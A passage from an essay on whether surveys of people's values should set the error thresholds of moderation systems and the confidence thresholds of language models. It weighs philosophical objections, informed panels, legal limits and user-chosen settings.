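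### Valuing something does not make it valuable

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. G. E. Moore objected in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that "desirable" means what people ought to desire, which may differ from what they do desire. Survey values face the same objection. If most people in a town despise a minority, they may rate a model's failure to detect an attack on that minority as harmless. A platform would be wrong to use those values even though the survey measured them correctly.

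One reply is to use the preferences people would have if they were better informed. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), John Harsanyi distinguished between manifest and true preferences. Manifest preferences are the ones people show in their behaviour, including those based on mistakes. True preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing.

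Peter Railton's version, in *Facts and Values* (1986), is based on what a person would want, if fully informed, for their actual, less informed self. This avoids the problem that a fully informed person would have no use for a system that answers questions. They could still judge how cautious it should be for someone who doesn't know the answers.

On either account, a preference for confident falsehoods counts for little if it would disappear after people acted on a few of them. The same goes for high ratings from people who can't tell which answers are false. A better survey could let people use a system for a week, show them which answers were wrong and what the mistakes led to, and then ask for ratings.

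Informing people doesn't solve the problem of the hostile town, because they may know exactly how much an attack hurts and still not care. Harsanyi therefore excluded antisocial preferences such as malice, envy and sadism. This seems right, but the reason for it is a moral judgement that can't come from the survey.

Nobody can be fully informed, and whoever selects the facts has some influence over the result. In Boone and colleagues' colonoscopy survey, some participants changed their minds after seeing extra slides about the harms. Slides about dying of bowel cancer might have moved people in the other direction. Presenting both would be fairer, but someone would still have to decide how much of each to show.

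### The developer's unasked choice

The main reply to all these objections is that a developer can't avoid putting a value on errors, because every threshold implies one. Without a survey, that value comes from the developer's guess, a product target or a software default.

Theocharis and colleagues cite legal research showing that American law and culture shaped the moderation rules of the largest platforms through the views of engineers and product teams in the United States. Americans are a small share of the world's social media users, and most of the people who live with those rules had no part in choosing them.

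User ratings may also influence language models without anyone asking how bad an error is. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues point out that ChatGPT sometimes shows users two responses and asks which they prefer, and that developers train models on such feedback. If users pick the more confident response, training can reward wrong answers. A survey that asks directly about errors and refusals would at least give the developer something to compare with these choices.

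This reply shows that the alternative to a survey also contains a valuation, but not that the survey's valuation is better. A developer may know how often a certain kind of error leads to injury, while respondents can only guess. A developer who followed the ratings in Nahar and colleagues' experiment would build a system that never refuses, and would probably serve users better by ignoring the ratings. A survey can also make a poor threshold harder to challenge, because a company asked why it chose 0.6 can say that its users chose it, which sounds like an answer even if the users were 68 people rating eight posts per outcome.

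The case for using a survey is strongest when respondents understand the outcomes and the developer has no special knowledge of them. It makes sense to ask people how much a one-day delay bothers them, but not how likely a threatening post is to lead to violence.

### Using survey values within limits

A developer can use survey values without treating them as final. For example, a platform could convene an informed panel of 40 randomly chosen people, who would spend a weekend hearing from moderators, targets of abuse and people whose harmless posts the system had hidden. They would look at what the system does at several thresholds, discuss the results and vote. SocialNet participants had about half a minute per post, so a panel would give much more considered answers. But 40 people can't represent every group, a few confident speakers may sway the rest, and the organisers choose the evidence.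 Running two panels with different organisers would show how much these problems matter. If one panel settled on 0.8 and the other on 0.5, neither result would be very trustworthy.

Another option is to survey the people an error affects. Targets of hate speech could rate false negatives, and people who have lost readers because their posts were wrongly flagged could rate false positives. They know the harm better than other respondents, but each group considers only one side of the trade-off. Combining their ratings again raises the problem of comparing how strongly different people feel. Asking both groups about both errors would help, because some people have experienced both.

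To protect people whom a majority might ignore, a platform can also let the law or experts set limits and use a survey to choose a threshold between them. For example, a regulator might require at least 0.99 confidence before a system allows a possible threat without a check, but permit any threshold from 0.7 to 0.95 for a possible insult. If a survey gave 0.8 for insults, the platform would use that value, but if it gave 0.5, the platform would use the minimum of 0.7.

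Barnoy suggests a similar division of work, in which professional moderators handle decisions with legal or safety risks, AI sorts large numbers of comments, and users' judgements show what a community will tolerate. But experts have their own values, and if the limits are very narrow, the survey changes nothing.

Thresholds that users set themselves work best when the consequences fall mostly on the user. Someone who wants ideas for a quiz might accept a language model's answers at 60% confidence, while someone checking the dose of a medicine might want 99%. The model has to follow the setting, and the models that He and colleagues trained did so only partly. Users also need to see what the setting does, since the film experiments show that they can badly overestimate the AI. The control could display, "At this setting, the system answers 70 of 100 questions and gets four wrong." Many people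 will never change the setting, so someone still has to choose the default, and a survey of informed users would be a reasonable way to do it.

Personal settings are much less suitable for moderation. A user can choose to see more doubtful posts, but that choice doesn't protect someone whose address appears in one of them. Someone who writes a harmless post also can't make other people's filters more lenient. For these errors, the most defensible threshold seems to be one based, within legal limits, on the values of both the people whom abuse targets and the people whose posts the system might wrongly hide.
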